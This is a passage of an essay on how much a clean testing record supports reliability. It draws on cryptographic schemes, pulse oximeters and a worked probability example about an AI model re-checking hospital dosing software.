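Public reporting can also be biased toward hiding failures. Anderson contrasted aviation, where every crash leads to a public investigation, with cryptography, where governments hid their failures and British banks denied theirs. Someone who counted only public reports in 1990 would have concluded that cash machines almost never went wrong. Published cases can make clean records look too weak or too strong, depending on who benefits from publishing them.

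### From past searches to present ones

Philosophers of science have debated a similar argument for decades. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed scientific theories that had been successful in their time and are now thought false. Many philosophers took the list as a reason to doubt today's successful theories. Kyle Stanford (2006) gave a version closer to testing, arguing that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the alternatives that later replaced their theories, so today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. One reply is that present theories have passed many more tests than the old ones had, so the old ones are not a fair sample.

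The same reply applies to a tester who argues from HAWK or SIKE to some other clean record. The one-in-five rate comes from new mathematical designs, which rival experts had good reason to attack. Someone judging HAWK after its second round could reasonably have started from that rate, because HAWK was the same sort of design in the same sort of competition. The hospital has no such reason to apply the rate to its dosing program. The program may be much simpler than a signature scheme, which would make a hidden failure less likely, but probably nobody has tried nearly as hard to break it.

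In Norton's terms, applying a rate from one field to another requires a fact that links them. Knowing that both passed a long review isn't enough, because we would still not know how likely a failure was at the start or how good the review was at finding one.

Cryptanalysts could not have found the banks' failures, and tests on light-skinned volunteers could not have revealed the oximeters' errors, however long either search had continued. By contrast, the experts reviewing HAWK could have found its weakness but hadn't yet. To help judge which situation is more likely, a tester in any field can list the kinds of failure the search could not have detected. The list will be incomplete, but if it includes failures that would arise in common use, such as errors on patients with dark skin, the tester has a reason to change the search before extending it.

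### When a stronger searcher arrives

Suppose a group of hospitals has searched 200 dosing programs, rejected 90 as faulty and passed 110. They believe the search catches 90% of faulty programs. If so, 100 of the programs were faulty and ten of those passed, which means a program that passed has about a 9% chance of being faulty.

The hospitals then get an AI model that catches 80% of the faulty programs the first search missed and raises no false alarms. They try it on 50 of the 110 programs, chosen at random, and it finds failures in eight. So about ten of the 50, or 20%, were faulty, more than twice the share the hospitals expected. The first search must have caught only about 80% of the faulty programs instead of 90%.

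These findings make a clean record from the old search weaker evidence, so each of the 60 programs that the model hasn't examined now has about a 20% chance of having a failure, up from 9%. Of the 42 that passed both searches, only about two are faulty, so the chance for each has fallen to about 5%.

This depends on what the new searcher finds. If the model had found failures in only two of the 50 programs, the estimated share of faulty programs would have been 5%. The hospitals would then have had reason to trust the old search more than before, even for programs the model had never examined. Inventing a stronger searcher is not in itself evidence that any particular program has a failure.

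The hospitals also need support for the 80% figure, and the model's successes don't provide it. A model may find many failures that people missed and still be unable to find others. Mythos Preview learned from the published literature which attacks were worth trying, and its reluctance to attack AES suggests that it also learned which were considered hopeless. If the new searcher misses some of the same failures as the old one, passing again is weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

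Stronger searchers matter even more when an adversary can use them. In cryptography, a weakness that nobody can find does no harm, so users have often needed only the claim that no attacker can find a failure, even if one exists. That claim can suddenly become false without any change to the system. It may also need to hold for years, because the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, as Matishak and Martin report. A searcher who doesn't exist yet can therefore expose a message sent today. A better searcher doesn't endanger the hospital's ordinary patients in this way. If the hospital's program gives a wrong dose for two medicines that one patient in a million takes together, the searcher doesn't make that patient any more likely to arrive, and may find the failure first.
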